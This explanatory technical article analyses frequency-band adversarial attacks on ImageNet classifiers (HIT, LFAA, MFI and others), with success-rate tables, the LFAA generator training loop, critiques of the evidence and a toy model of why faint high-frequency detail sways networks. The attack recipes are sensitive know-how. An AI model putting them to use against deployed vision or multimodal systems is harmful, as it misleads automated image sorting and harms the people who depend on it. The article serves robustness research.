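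Vision researchers measure such differences as contrast, which is the difference between the brightest and darkest light divided by their sum. The two budgets give contrasts of about 27% and 42%. Under good conditions people can detect fine stripes with a contrast of 1% or 2%, so even at the smaller budget the pattern should be easy to see on a clear sky or a painted wall. It is harder to spot on grass or gravel, where the photograph already has strong detail.

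Zhang and colleagues describe HIT's changes as less perceptible than those of three competing attacks, including BIA and the earlier no-box attack, at a budget of 16. They base this on example images, without ratings from viewers, and all the attacks compared are fairly visible. They also note that large tiles are easier to see than small ones. This favours the default tile size for attacking ordinary networks, where small tiles are also more effective.

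The errors matter even when the distortion is visible. A classifier that calls a teapot a shower curtain because of faint overlaid rings is still wrong, and a system that sorts images automatically may have no person looking at them. But a claim that an attack is "imperceptible" needs stronger evidence than an L-infinity budget of 16, and HIT at 25.5 should count as a test with visible distortion.

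### Why so many images become shower curtains

HIT does not target a particular label, but some wrong labels are much more common than others. With 6 by 6 tiles of circles and a budget of 16, "shower curtain" accounted for 75.75% of ResNet-152's errors. The other networks also favoured particular wrong labels. The last column below gives the share of all attacked images that each network labelled "shower curtain", calculated by multiplying that label's share of the network's errors by the attack's success rate against that network.

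| Network | Most common wrong label | Share of errors | "Shower curtain", share of all attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Spider web | 27.9% | 10% |
| Inception-v3 | Shower curtain | 34.0% | 31% |
| ResNet-152 | Shower curtain | 75.8% | 66% |
| DenseNet-121 | Peacock | 39.0% | 15% |
| WideResNet-101 | Spider web | 27.0% | under 3% |
| SENet | Shower curtain | 13.6% | 10% |
| PNASNet | Shower curtain | 33.8% | 28% |
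| ShuffleNet-v2 | Umbrella | 20.6% | 8% |
| SqueezeNet | Bottle cap | 35.1% | 25% |
| MobileNet-v2 | Shower curtain | 47.7% | 47% |

Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing the pattern with photographs of shower curtains. The high bands of the photographs they show contain repeated circles much like the drawn ones, so they suggest that the pattern dominates the network's response to the image. The other common wrong labels fit this explanation, since a spider web has rings of thread and a peacock's tail has rows of round eyespots. "Maze" and "coil" were also among VGG-19's most common errors.

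The clustering of the wrong labels is good evidence that the added pattern pushes images towards particular classes. If the networks were failing only because the source had lost detail, we would expect the wrong labels to depend more on the source, with dogs becoming other dogs and teapots becoming jugs. If HIT had been aimed at "shower curtain", it would have succeeded on about 24% of the images, averaged over the ten networks. Wang and colleagues' bull mastiff photograph had a success rate of between 0.3% and 6.1% for its own class, on a partly different set of networks.

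That comparison is biased toward HIT, because "shower curtain" was picked after the results were in, as the most successful of 1,000 possible labels, whereas the bull mastiff was fixed beforehand. The circles don't help an attacker who wants "bull mastiff" or "ambulance", and even one who wants "shower curtain" would do badly against WideResNet.

The similarity between the pattern and the photographs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues show only a few shower curtains with matching circles. They do not measure how common such curtains are in ImageNet, or whether other classes match the pattern better. These networks may instead give the label "shower curtain" to many regular patterns that cover a whole picture. Co and colleagues show an example in which procedural noise changed a classifier's top label for a tabby cat to "shower curtain". The third label was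 "quilt", which is also patterned cloth that often fills the frame.

A tester could distinguish these explanations by predicting labels before running the attack. If the label depends on matching detail, parallel bars should tend to produce labels such as "radiator", and a honeycomb pattern should tend to produce "honeycomb". If most regular patterns produce "shower curtain" whatever their shape, that label is closer to a default. The tester could also show each network the pattern on a plain grey background to see how it labels the drawing without a source image.

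Zhang and colleagues thought the clustering might make targeted attacks possible, and proposed building texture from many images of the target class into the pattern.

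## Producing the high band with a trained generator or during a gradient attack

LFAA's trained generator produces the kind of class-specific pattern that Zhang and colleagues proposed. Other attacks mix frequency bands only while computing gradients, so the finished image contains no band from another image.

### How LFAA builds an image

Let $g_\theta(x, c)$ be the generator's output for a source $x$ and a target class $c$, where $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights. With $G$ for the Gaussian kernel, Wang and colleagues compute

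$$x^{\text{adv}} = \text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(G*x + g_\theta(x, c)\big).$$

The generator receives the target class as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that class's position, so one generator can target several classes. Wang and colleagues took this design from C-GSP, an earlier attack by Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) whose generator adds its output to the unblurred source.

Training needs a surrogate model $F$, whose weights stay fixed. The generator learns to minimise

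$$\mathbb{E}_{x,c}\Big[\text{CE}\big(F(x^{\text{adv}}),\, c\big)\Big],$$

where CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to class $c$. It is 4.6 if that probability is 1% and 0.1 if it is 90%. The training loop has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of photographs and a batch of target classes.
2. Run them through the generator, add each output to the blurred photograph, and clip the result to the budget.
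3. Feed the finished images to the surrogate and compute the cross-entropy for the target classes.
4. Trace the gradient back through the surrogate and the clip, and use it to update the generator's weights.
5. Repeat until the generator converges.

Wang and colleagues trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. After training, an attack takes one pass through the generator and needs no gradients.

The clip passes no gradient back from a pixel value that has reached the budget. If the generator's output were zero, the attack would only remove the source's high band, which by the earlier bell-curve estimate changes about half of the pixel values by more than 16 levels. A generator whose outputs start near zero would therefore learn from only part of each picture at first.

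### What "low-frequency" means in the name

The name refers to the blurred source, to which the attack adds its pattern, whereas earlier attacks such as *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2019) restrict the perturbation itself to low frequencies. Before clipping, LFAA's perturbation is

$$\delta = g_\theta(x, c) - x_{\text{high}},$$

which is the formula for a donor photograph with the generator's output in place of $d_{\text{high}}$.

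The generator's output, unlike a donor's high band, is not filtered, so it can contain frequencies below the cutoff. Wang and colleagues intend this, and describe the output as target-class texture plus noise that disturbs the source's low-frequency shape. LFAA is therefore a looser hybrid than HIT, and its results cannot be credited to the high band alone.

LFAA and C-GSP can in principle reach the same finished images, despite the blur. The generator receives the source as input, so it could output $x_{\text{high}} + p$, which restores the missing detail and adds any perturbation $p$. The blur changes where training starts and makes some solutions easier to find, in particular those that remove the source's own detail.

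### Targeted transfer at a budget of 16

For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues picked four target classes at random and attacked 1,000 validation images, one from each ImageNet class. The table gives the percentage of images that each network assigned to the target class. Brackets mark results on the surrogate, which the averages leave out.

| Network attacked | LFAA, ResNet-50 surrogate | C-GSP, ResNet-50 surrogate | LFAA, DenseNet-121 surrogate | C-GSP, DenseNet-121 surrogate | LFAA, VGG-19 surrogate | C-GSP, VGG-19 surrogate |
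|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | (95.8) | (92.4) | 72.9 | 51.7 | 29.6 | 19.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.1 | 55.2 | (94.5) | (92.7) | 29.3 | 22.6 |
| VGG-19 | 66.6 | 36.2 | 48.7 | 33.6 | (93.7) | (92.0) |
| Inception-v3 | 38.9 | 29.9 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Inception-v4 | 33.8 | 24.3 | 39.2 | 17.9 | 7.7 | 11.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 15.2 | 11.5 | 26.0 | 12.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Average transfer | 46.9 | 31.4 | 44.0 | 29.0 | 15.9 | 12.7 |

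LFAA transferred better than C-GSP in 14 of the 15 combinations. The exception was transfer from VGG-19 to Inception-v4, where C-GSP reached 11.7% and LFAA 7.7%. The surrogate matters more than which of the two attacks is used, since C-GSP trained on ResNet-50 transferred about twice as well on average as LFAA trained on VGG-19. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design could get anything from 2% to 80%.

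LFAA also does worse than most gradient attacks, including MI-FGSM, on the surrogate. A generator has to work for every image with one set of weights, while a gradient attack computes a separate perturbation for each image. LFAA beat C-GSP against some defended networks but not others.

The comparison with C-GSP is the best available evidence that blurring the source helps, because the two generators share an architecture. But Wang and colleagues ran each competing method with the settings from its own paper, so C-GSP may have been trained on different data or on a different schedule. A controlled test would train one generator twice on the same photographs, once with the blur and once without.

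They also claim a large lead over attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image. The best of these in their tests, the Logits attack, raises the surrogate's raw score for the target class, and had a success rate of 9.8% when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Later gradient attacks have closed this gap. In the benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran targeted attacks for 300 steps on ResNet-50 with the same budget. The strongest, L2T, chooses a combination of image transformations at each step, and had a targeted success rate of 80.5% on VGG-16 and 79.4% on Inception-v3. LFAA's rates from the same type of surrogate were 66.6% on VGG-19 and 38.9% on Inception-v3. The test images and target classes differed, so the size of L2T's lead is uncertain, but strong targeted transfer no longer seems to require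 a trained generator. A generator is still faster once trained.

### More target classes, and the width of the blur

Four target classes are a small sample, and some classes are much easier to imitate than others. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 100 randomly chosen classes, divided between two generators that covered 50 each. Every test image received one random target from the 100. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the targeted rates were:

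| Network attacked | LFAA | C-GSP | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.8% | 18.0% | 5.8% |
| VGG-19 | 31.0% | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 18.0% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| Inception-v4 | 10.9% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 9.2% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

LFAA's average fell from 44.0% to 21.8%, and C-GSP's from 29.0% to 9.2%. LFAA's relative lead grew, but an attacker who needs an arbitrary class should expect about half of LFAA's 44.0% success rate. The drops may come from harder classes or from the generator having to learn 50 patterns instead of a few, and the test doesn't separate the two.

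Some of the weaker baselines' results in this second test look like copying errors. The paper gives two attacks, MI-FGSM and Po+Trip, exactly the same five success rates. It also gives a third attack, TIM, the same five rates as in the test with four classes, although the targets had changed. These figures don't affect the comparison with C-GSP, but they aren't reliable enough to cite without rerunning the attacks.

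With a DenseNet-121 surrogate, setting $k$ to 3 or below gave unsatisfactory transfer to ResNet-50, and values above 5 sharply reduced transfer to VGG-19 and Inception-v3. A small $k$ brings LFAA close to a generator without blur, so the poor transfer to ResNet-50 is some indirect evidence that the blur helps on at least one target. A large $k$ uses more of the budget, which may leave less for the generator. The value $k = 4$ was not the best for every network. Wang and colleagues chose it for its average performance over the six networks in their main results, so the reported rates may be slightly optimistic.

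They also sent some LFAA images to Google Cloud Vision. In the published example, the service labeled an image "snake" when the attack's target was "rock snake". As with HIT's test on the same service, the example is given without a success rate.

### What the gain over a pasted photograph supports

DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and Inception-v3 labeled images with the bull mastiff's high band as "bull mastiff" less than 2% of the time, while LFAA, trained on ResNet-50, succeeded on 39 to 80% of the images. The gap is far too large to be explained by the choice of classes, and it shows that a change of at most 16 levels can make networks the attacker never used give a chosen label.

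It doesn't show that real detail from the target class would do the same, because the generator differs from a pasted photograph in several ways at once. The generator optimises its pattern against a classifier, adapts it to each source, allows for the clip during training, and may use low frequencies as well as high ones.

The training loss also doesn't compare the pattern with photographs of the target class, so the generator learns about bull mastiffs only from the surrogate's output on the finished image. Wang and colleagues describe the patterns as repeated, structured and "semantic", and believe they contain information about the target class. But any pattern that raises the surrogate's probability for "bull mastiff" lowers the loss, and that pattern could be exaggerated fur, an arrangement that never occurs on a dog, or something a person wouldn't connect with dogs.

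Transfer to other networks shows that the pattern does not exploit only one surrogate's quirks. It is weaker evidence that the pattern contains natural detail, because all six networks were trained on ImageNet and may share the same shortcuts.

Two tests would narrow this down. The first is to keep only the frequencies above the cutoff in the LFAA perturbation, rescale it to its original RMS within the budget, and attack the networks again. If the targeted rate stays high, the fine detail is enough. The second is to build a pattern without a network, by repeating real patches of the target's texture, such as mastiff fur, across the image as HIT repeats its circles. If this comes close to LFAA's targeted rate, natural detail is enough, and the single pasted photograph failed because it supplied too little of it in the wrong places.

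### Mixed-Frequency Inputs

A gradient attack tends to overfit its surrogate, so the perturbation relies on peculiarities that the target network doesn't share. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples Through Mixed Frequency Inputs* attributes part of this overfitting to the close link that networks learn between high-frequency detail and labels. Its method, Mixed-Frequency Inputs (MFI), breaks the link by computing the gradient on hybrids that contain other photographs' high bands.

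The method starts from Admix, an earlier attack that computes gradients on the source plus a faint copy of another photograph, $x + \eta x'$. Splitting both pictures into bands gives

$$x_{\text{low}} + x_{\text{high}} + \eta\, x'_{\text{low}} + \eta\, x'_{\text{high}}.$$

MFI drops the source's high band, adds the other photograph's high band at full strength, and replaces the faint low band with random noise $\xi$. The result is the hard version, and the soft version keeps a random share of the source's detail:

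$$\tilde{x}_{\text{hard}} = x_{\text{low}} + x'_{\text{high}} + \xi, \qquad \tilde{x}_{\text{soft}} = x_{\text{low}} + (1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{high}} + \lambda\, x'_{\text{high}} + \xi.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to HIT's weight. At each of ten steps, the attack mixes the current image with three photographs of other classes, makes five copies of each mixture at different brightness scales, and averages the 15 gradients. It then adds momentum, moves every pixel of the current image by 1.6 levels according to the sign of the result, and clips the total change to at most 16 levels per pixel.

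MFI then discards the hybrids. The finished image is the original source plus ten small gradient steps, so the hybrids are never given to the target network and don't have to meet the budget. A high MFI success rate is therefore weak evidence that replacing an image's high band fools a classifier. MFI is also untargeted, so the other photographs are not meant to steer the label towards their own classes.

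With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the hard version fooled ResNet-50 on 80.7% of the images and the soft version on 82.4%, compared with 40.3% for MI-FGSM. But MI-FGSM computes only one gradient per step, while MFI computes 15. Admix also computes 15, which makes it a fairer baseline, and MFI beat it on every network other than the surrogate. Using four surrogates at once raised the average success rate to 93.7% on adversarially trained networks. With further input transformations, the soft version averaged 92.7% against other defences.

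The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues gives a less flattering picture. They ran 19 attacks of this type on ResNet-50 under common settings and averaged success over 13 targets, including the surrogate and five defences:

| Attack | What it changes while computing gradients | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Nothing | 38.3% |
| Admix | Adds faint copies of other photographs | 56.6% |
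| MFI | Swaps in other photographs' high bands, adds noise | 67.8% |
| SSM | Rescales the image's own frequencies at random, adds noise | 68.7% |
| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks of the image | 74.0% |
| L2T | Chooses combinations of transformations | 76.4% |
| OPS | Applies many operators and random perturbations | 91.2% |

MFI ranks tenth of the 19. The MFI paper reported that MFI beat SSM, so the order seems to depend on the surrogate and the settings. Wang, Ge and colleagues found similar reversals elsewhere, and warn that many papers in this field compare new attacks with weak or mismatched baselines. SSM uses no other photograph yet does about as well as MFI, so MFI's success doesn't show that high-frequency detail from other classes is essential.

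The noise makes the role of the other photographs even less certain. MFI cuts at 100 cycles in a 299-pixel image, far above HIT's 14. A photograph's detail above that cutoff has an RMS of roughly 9 to 16 levels, by the spectral estimates used earlier. The noise has a standard deviation of 32 levels per pixel and an RMS of about 26 levels in the same band, so it is stronger than the detail MFI swaps in. However, the paper reports testing the components separately and finding that the swapped detail mainly helped against normally trained networks and the noise against robust ones.

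Part of MFI's gain could also come from an unnoticed low-pass filter on the gradient. In the hard version, the source image affects the hybrid only through its low band, so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the source contains no frequencies above the cutoff, whichever photograph supplies the high band. This assumes the code follows the printed formula and takes the gradient with respect to the source rather than the hybrid. Applying the same filter to MI-FGSM's gradient, without a second photograph, would measure how much of the gain comes from the filter.

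### Later attacks that mix or filter bands

Several later attacks take the band they mix in from the source image itself. Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Exploring Frequencies via Feature Mixing and Meta-Learning for Improving Adversarial Transferability*, feed a clean image's two bands separately through the surrogate and store its internal responses. During the attack, they blend these responses into those for the adversarial image at a randomly chosen layer. Feeding in the whole adversarial image worked better against normally trained networks, while feeding in only its low band worked better against defended ones. When they used both in the same ten-step attack, giving more steps to one improved results against the kind of network it suited and worsened them against the other. They therefore take several trial steps with the low band, then average whole-image gradients at the points reached.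 Their attack scored 60.7% in the 2026 benchmark, below MFI.

*Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* replaces random blocks of the source image with blocks from photographs of another class before its frequency step, which mixes the picture's cosine spectrum with a rotated copy of itself. A half turn would move the strongest, lowest frequencies to the high-frequency corner, so the rotation can add a lot of scrambled fine detail. The attack uses these pictures to decide which internal features to disrupt, then makes the adversarial example from the original source.

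In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion*, Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025) add noise that they describe as weighted towards high frequencies, and combine the gradient at several scales. Their abstract reports an average gain of 23.6 points over BSR on eight defended models, but that figure is for one surrogate, Inception-v3. The gains for the other three surrogates were 16.2, 12.0 and 2.8 points. The printed formula multiplies the noise by its weight before the Fourier transform. This makes the noise stronger towards one corner of the image and leaves its average spectrum flat. Unless the code differs from the formula, the gains can't be due to noise concentrated at high frequencies.

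Two papers from 2026 work on the gradient directly and disagree about its high band. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) attacks commercial language models that accept images. It treats the gradient's high frequencies as noise specific to the surrogate, and multiplies each frequency by

$$\phi(d) = (1-d)^p,$$

where $d$ runs from 0 for the average level to 1 for the highest frequency. With $p = 1$, a wave halfway up the scale loses half its amplitude. *Season* (2026) separates the high-frequency part of the gradient and keeps it, using a mask based on the image's salient regions to direct it at background textures. The two positions are compatible if high-frequency gradients transfer well in textured backgrounds and poorly on the main object. Running one attack with the high band kept everywhere, removed everywhere,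 and kept only in the background would test that.

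## Why a small high-frequency change can carry class information

The usual explanation for results like LFAA's has three premises. First, the high band holds little of an image's energy, so an attacker can replace much of it while changing the image only slightly. Second, the band still contains enough information to predict the image's class. Third, networks trained in the ordinary way use that information. The explanation needs all three. An attacker could not insert a class using a band that carried no class information, and replacing the band would not change the label if networks ignored it.

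### A classifier with two inputs

A very small classifier shows how the premises fit together. Suppose it has to tell teapots from bull mastiffs using only two numbers from each photograph, $u$ from the low band and $v$ from the high band. Within each class, the two numbers are independent and normally distributed.

| | Teapot average | Mastiff average | Gap | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
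| Low band, $u$ | 5 | −5 | 10 | 10 |
| High band, $v$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The classifier adds the two numbers with weights and answers "teapot" if the total is positive. For bell curves like these, the best weight for each number is its gap divided by its squared spread, which gives $10/100 = 0.1$ for the low band and $1/1 = 1$ for the high band:

$$s = 0.1\,u + 1\,v.$$

A typical teapot scores $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. If an attacker replaces its high band with a typical mastiff's, the score falls to $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, a tie. Replacing its low band instead also produces a tie, at $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$. Both replacements lower the score by 1, but replacing the high band changes the input by 1, while replacing the low band changes it by 10.

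With $\Delta$ for the gap and $\sigma$ for the spread, replacing a band moves the score by

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma^2} \times \Delta = \left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)^2,$$

while the norm of the change is $\Delta$. Making a band ten times fainter divides both its gap and its spread by ten. The effect on the score stays the same, and the change needed to produce it is ten times smaller.

The classifier outputs the donor's class if the high band is more reliable. With a high-band spread of 0.5, the best weight rises to $1/0.25 = 4$, and a typical teapot scores $0.5 + 2 = 2.5$. If the teapot's high band is replaced with a mastiff's, the score is $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$ and the classifier outputs "mastiff". If its low band is replaced instead, the score is $-0.5 + 2 = 1.5$ and the classifier still outputs "teapot".

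Real photographs vary around these averages. At a spread of 1, the classifier mislabels 24% of unaltered teapots and 50% of teapots with a mastiff's high-frequency band. At a spread of 0.5, the figures are 13% and 75%.

The example also shows why the spectrum of an adversarial perturbation is weak evidence of which band is more informative. At a spread of 1, each band alone gives 69% accuracy. But the gradient of the score is (0.1, 1), so a change in the high band moves the score ten times as much as an equal change in the low band. A gradient attacker with a limit on the L2 norm therefore puts ten times as much change into the high band.

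### How weak the high band is

How faint the high band is depends on the cutoff. By the earlier spectral estimates, it holds only 4 to 12% of a photograph's contrast energy with a cutoff of 65 cycles per image width, but 19 to 42% at HIT's setting of $k = 4$. The premise that the high band is faint is therefore much more accurate for a high cutoff than for the split used in the two attack papers.

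A faint band is also easy to mask with noise. In the doctoral thesis *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, Luo (2025) compared the energy of natural images with that of perturbations at each frequency. The perturbations included white noise and several gradient attacks, each scaled to a tenth of the image's energy. The ratio of image energy to perturbation energy fell steeply as frequency rose. White noise has the same energy at every frequency, while a photograph has less energy at higher frequencies, so the noise masks fine detail first.

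Adding noise with a spread of 1 to both inputs of the two-input classifier barely changes the low band's ratio of gap to spread, from 1 to 0.995, but lowers the high band's ratio to 0.71. That drop alone can cause untargeted errors.

The output of a network that uses a faint band has to change a lot in response to a small change in the input. Luo found some support for this on CIFAR-10, where a small convolutional network trained on high-frequency versions of the pictures had larger input gradients than one trained on low-frequency versions. When Luo trained further networks on progressively less blurred pictures, the largest gradient over 500 validation images also tended to rise.

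The relevant evidence here is the thesis's experiments. Its theorem linking steepness to frequency does not establish this point, because frequency in the theorem means how quickly the network's output oscillates as one moves through the space of all possible images, whereas spatial frequency is how quickly brightness alternates across a single image.

### Whether the high band predicts the class

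Zhang, Luo and colleagues, whose frequency-limited attacks came up earlier, tested this most directly. They used sharp filters to split 224-pixel-wide ImageNet photographs into ring-shaped frequency bands, each 15 cycles wide. They trained a separate MobileNetV1, a small convolutional network, from scratch on each band and tested it on photographs filtered the same way.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Standard" means a network trained on unfiltered photographs, which labels 73.2% of unfiltered test images correctly. The last column gives its accuracy on whole images after a repeated gradient attack aimed at that ring alone. Guessing would score 0.1%.

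| Ring, cycles per image width | Trained and tested on the ring | Standard network, ring alone | Standard network, ring attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 58.6 | 11.4 | 17.5 |
| 15–30 | 59.3 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 30–45 | 59.8 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| 45–60 | 59.5 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| 60–75 | 58.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 75–90 | 57.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 90–105 | 56.2 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| 105–120 | 52.8 | 0.1 | 6.8 |

Networks trained on any single frequency ring up to 120 cycles reached more than 50% accuracy over 1,000 classes. A row of 224 pixels can hold at most 112 cycles, so higher frequencies exist only in diagonal directions, but a network trained on everything above 120 cycles still reached 41.5%.

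The class can be predicted from the ring from 105 to 120 cycles nearly as well as from the lowest ring, which holds more than half of a photograph's contrast energy. By the earlier spectral estimates, the 105 to 120 ring holds only about 1 to 3% of that energy, or 5 to 10 levels of typical pixel change. Fully swapping this ring between two photographs would therefore mostly fit within a budget of 16.

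Individual classes showed a similar pattern. Most were either easy in every ring or hard in every ring, and few were recognisable only from coarse or only from fine content. Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that the bands hold largely redundant information. A hybrid's low band therefore still carries information about the source's class after the swap, and the donor's detail has to outweigh it.

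*High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* seems to contradict these results. It trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures that a sharp filter had reduced to one band, and the paper reports accuracy on the original test pictures:

| Boundary, cycles per image width | Trained on the low band | Trained on the high band |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
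| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

With ten classes, random guessing would score 10%. Each high-band network had fitted at least 93% of its training pictures, which at first looks like pure memorisation.

However, the two experiments used different test images. Zhang, Luo and colleagues filtered the test photographs in the same way as the training photographs, but the CIFAR-10 experiment tested the networks on whole pictures. A network trained only on faint outlines and grain was therefore tested on images that also had strong coarse content. The mismatch is smaller for a network trained on the low band, because a slightly blurred picture looks much like the original. The low scores show that a network trained on the high band performs poorly when an unfamiliar low band is present, but not that the high band fails to predict the class. Testing the same networks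 on filtered pictures would show whether the high band predicts the class.

Luo reports a more serious objection, from an experiment that trained a ResNet-18 on hybrids of STL10 pictures, which are 96 pixels wide and fall into ten classes. In one training set, each hybrid combined a picture's low band with the high band of a randomly chosen training picture, and its label came from the low-band picture. In the other set, the label came from the high-band picture. The network fitted both sets well, but after training on the high-band labels it generalised poorly to the validation pictures.

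This was a harder task than learning from a ring with everything else removed, because the borrowed low band was much stronger than the detail that determined the label and often pointed to another class. STL10 also has only 5,000 labelled training pictures, compared with about 1.2 million in ImageNet, so a network can more easily memorise fine detail than learn what the pictures in a class have in common. Training on ImageNet hybrids would separate the effect of the competing low band from that of the small training set. Until then, the safest reading is that the high band predicts the class when a network has plenty of examples and no competing low band.

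### How training reaches the faint band

In the two-input classifier, the high band needs a weight ten times as large as the low band's. If gradient descent fits the weights by least squares, it learns each weight at a speed roughly proportional to the average square of its input. That average is 125 for $u$ and 1.25 for $v$, so the classifier learns to use the low band about a hundred times faster than the high band.

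Real training also starts with coarse content. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* tracked a ResNet-18 during training by testing it on blurred copies of its training pictures. After one pass through the data, the network correctly labelled about 40% of the copies that kept only frequencies up to 4 cycles per image width. It picked up the finer content later, as its training accuracy rose.

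The order of learning changed when the labels were random. A network trained on shuffled labels took 300 passes instead of 100 to fit the pictures, and learned almost nothing from the lowest frequencies alone. If networks learned coarse content first only because it is stronger, we would expect some preference for it here too. The paper argues that they learn it first because people assign labels by what they see, which makes coarse content the most reliable guide to the label and the fastest way to reduce the loss. The strength of coarse content and its link to the labels probably both contribute.

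The paper also suggests a reason why networks learn to use fine detail. Many of them include batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network to similar sizes. Rescaling $u$ and $v$ to the same spread would give them equal weights and let the classifier learn both at about the same speed. In the experiments, networks with batch normalization picked up more information from both bands. When the training pictures contained only low frequencies, the benefit shrank as the band became narrower, which is consistent with this explanation. Rescaling $u$ and $v$ is only a loose model of batch normalization, however, because batch normalization rescales the outputs of learned filters, which don't correspond neatly to frequency bands.

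### Whether ordinary networks use the high band

In the ring experiment, the standard network is only 0.1% accurate, no better than guessing, when shown only the frequencies from 105 to 120 cycles. But a gradient attack aimed at the same ring cuts its accuracy on whole images from 73.2% to 6.8%.

The score on a ring alone shows whether the ring is sufficient for the network, while the attack shows whether changes there can alter an answer that also depends on the rest of the image. The two-input classifier would still label a teapot from $v$ alone with 69% accuracy, so its simple addition is a poor model of the standard network here. Zhang, Luo and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks need the low band as a basis for using the high one. An image without low frequencies is also unlike anything in the networks' training data.

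The attack column isn't a fair comparison of the rings, either. An outer ring contains many more waves than the innermost one, which gives the attacker more ways to build a harmful pattern. The ring from 105 to 120 cycles contains more than ten times as many. Some of each perturbation also leaks outside its ring.

The CIFAR-10 study shows eight test pictures that a ResNet-18 labelled correctly when given the whole image or only its high band, but mislabelled when given only its low band. To a person, the low-band versions look almost identical to the originals, while the high-band versions are barely recognisable. The bands were split at 12 cycles per image width.

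The study concludes from such pictures that if blurring a picture changes the network's label but not a person's, the network cannot be both right about the original and robust to changes as large as the blur, because an attacker can change the label by removing the high band. This argument does not establish a minimum size for a successful change, and at $k = 4$ a full blur usually exceeds a budget of 16.

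The eight pictures are selected examples, so they show that this can happen but not how often. As a control, the study split pictures into strong and weak components by singular value decomposition, a method often used to remove noise, and found far fewer pictures that behaved this way. The network was therefore using more than random noise in the high band.

### Why the cutoff decides which band matters more

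Zhang and colleagues built HIT on the claim that the high band plays a crucial role in classification. Zhang, Luo and colleagues call low frequencies the basis of a network's decisions. These claims conflict much more than the measurements behind them, because the two groups separate low from high frequencies at different cutoffs.

This table gives the accuracy of networks in the 2024 study when one sharp cutoff splits the image into two frequency bands. The standard network is the same one as before. Each retrained network was trained and tested on the same band.

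| Cutoff, cycles per image width | Standard, below | Standard, above | Retrained, below | Retrained, above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2% | 57.1% | 34.9% | 72.5% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 39.4% | 52.0% | 72.1% |
| 15 | 11.4% | 19.9% | 58.6% | 71.5% |
| 25 | 29.3% | 4.3% | 66.5% | 70.6% |
| 45 | 53.1% | 0.8% | 70.6% | 68.1% |
| 65 | 63.1% | 0.4% | 72.1% | 65.2% |
| 105 | 72.8% | 0.1% | 72.9% | 55.8% |

With a cutoff of 65 cycles, the standard network scores 63.1% on the low band and 0.4% on the high band. With a cutoff of 15 cycles, it scores 11.4% on the low band and 19.9% on the high band. HIT's filter cuts at about 14 cycles, close to the cutoff at which the high band is more useful. Much of what Zhang and colleagues call high-frequency content therefore counts as low-frequency in a study that cuts at 65.

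In the HIT tests, average accuracy on the high band overtook accuracy on the low band as the blur widened. We can estimate roughly where this should happen from the 2024 figures. Using straight lines between the measurements at 15 and 25 cycles, the two accuracies cross at about 17.5 cycles per image width, or 0.078 cycles per pixel. For HIT's 299-pixel images, this corresponds to a $k$ of about 3.2 if a network's accuracy depends on frequency per image, and 2.4 if it depends on frequency per pixel.

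Repeating the test will probably give somewhat different values, because HIT uses a gradual filter and different networks and test images, and the printed kernel leaks some of the low band into the high band.

Near the crossing, the standard network would get only about 16% of images right from either band alone. But at 15 cycles, a network trained on the high band reaches 71.5%, which is 1.7 percentage points below the standard network on whole images. The high band therefore contains class information, but the standard network learned to use it together with coarse content.

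Zhang, Luo and colleagues found the same general pattern in newer designs when they ran the standard-network sweep on ResNets, MobileNets, EfficientNets and two kinds of vision transformer, all published by 2021. Accuracy dropped sharply in all of them when low frequencies were missing, and the more accurate networks did better than the others on the low band. Using only frequencies up to 30 cycles, MobileNetV3-Large classified 115 of the 1,000 classes with over 70% accuracy. Such classes are probably harder to disturb by changing only fine detail.

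Zhang and colleagues add evidence from inside Inception-v3. They took the early feature maps, each the output of one learned filter, and compared their average responses in detailed and plain areas of an example photograph. About three quarters of the maps responded more strongly in the detailed areas, as expected of early filters that detect edges. But this compares areas of the picture, not frequencies, and near the edge of a dog the low band changes as well as the high one. The later layers could also give the minority of maps that respond more strongly to plain areas more influence on the final label.

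### When the bands disagree

The two bands of a hybrid conflict, and a network's accuracy on each band alone doesn't show how it will classify the combination. Zhang, Luo and colleagues claim that the high band usually determines the label. Their evidence comes from six neighbouring ImageNet classes, all spiders. They started with heavily blurred photographs and gradually restored the finer frequencies, while recording the confidence of MobileNetV3-Large and Swin-T, a transformer. With only low frequencies present, both networks labelled every example "barn spider", but the label changed to the correct species as detail returned.

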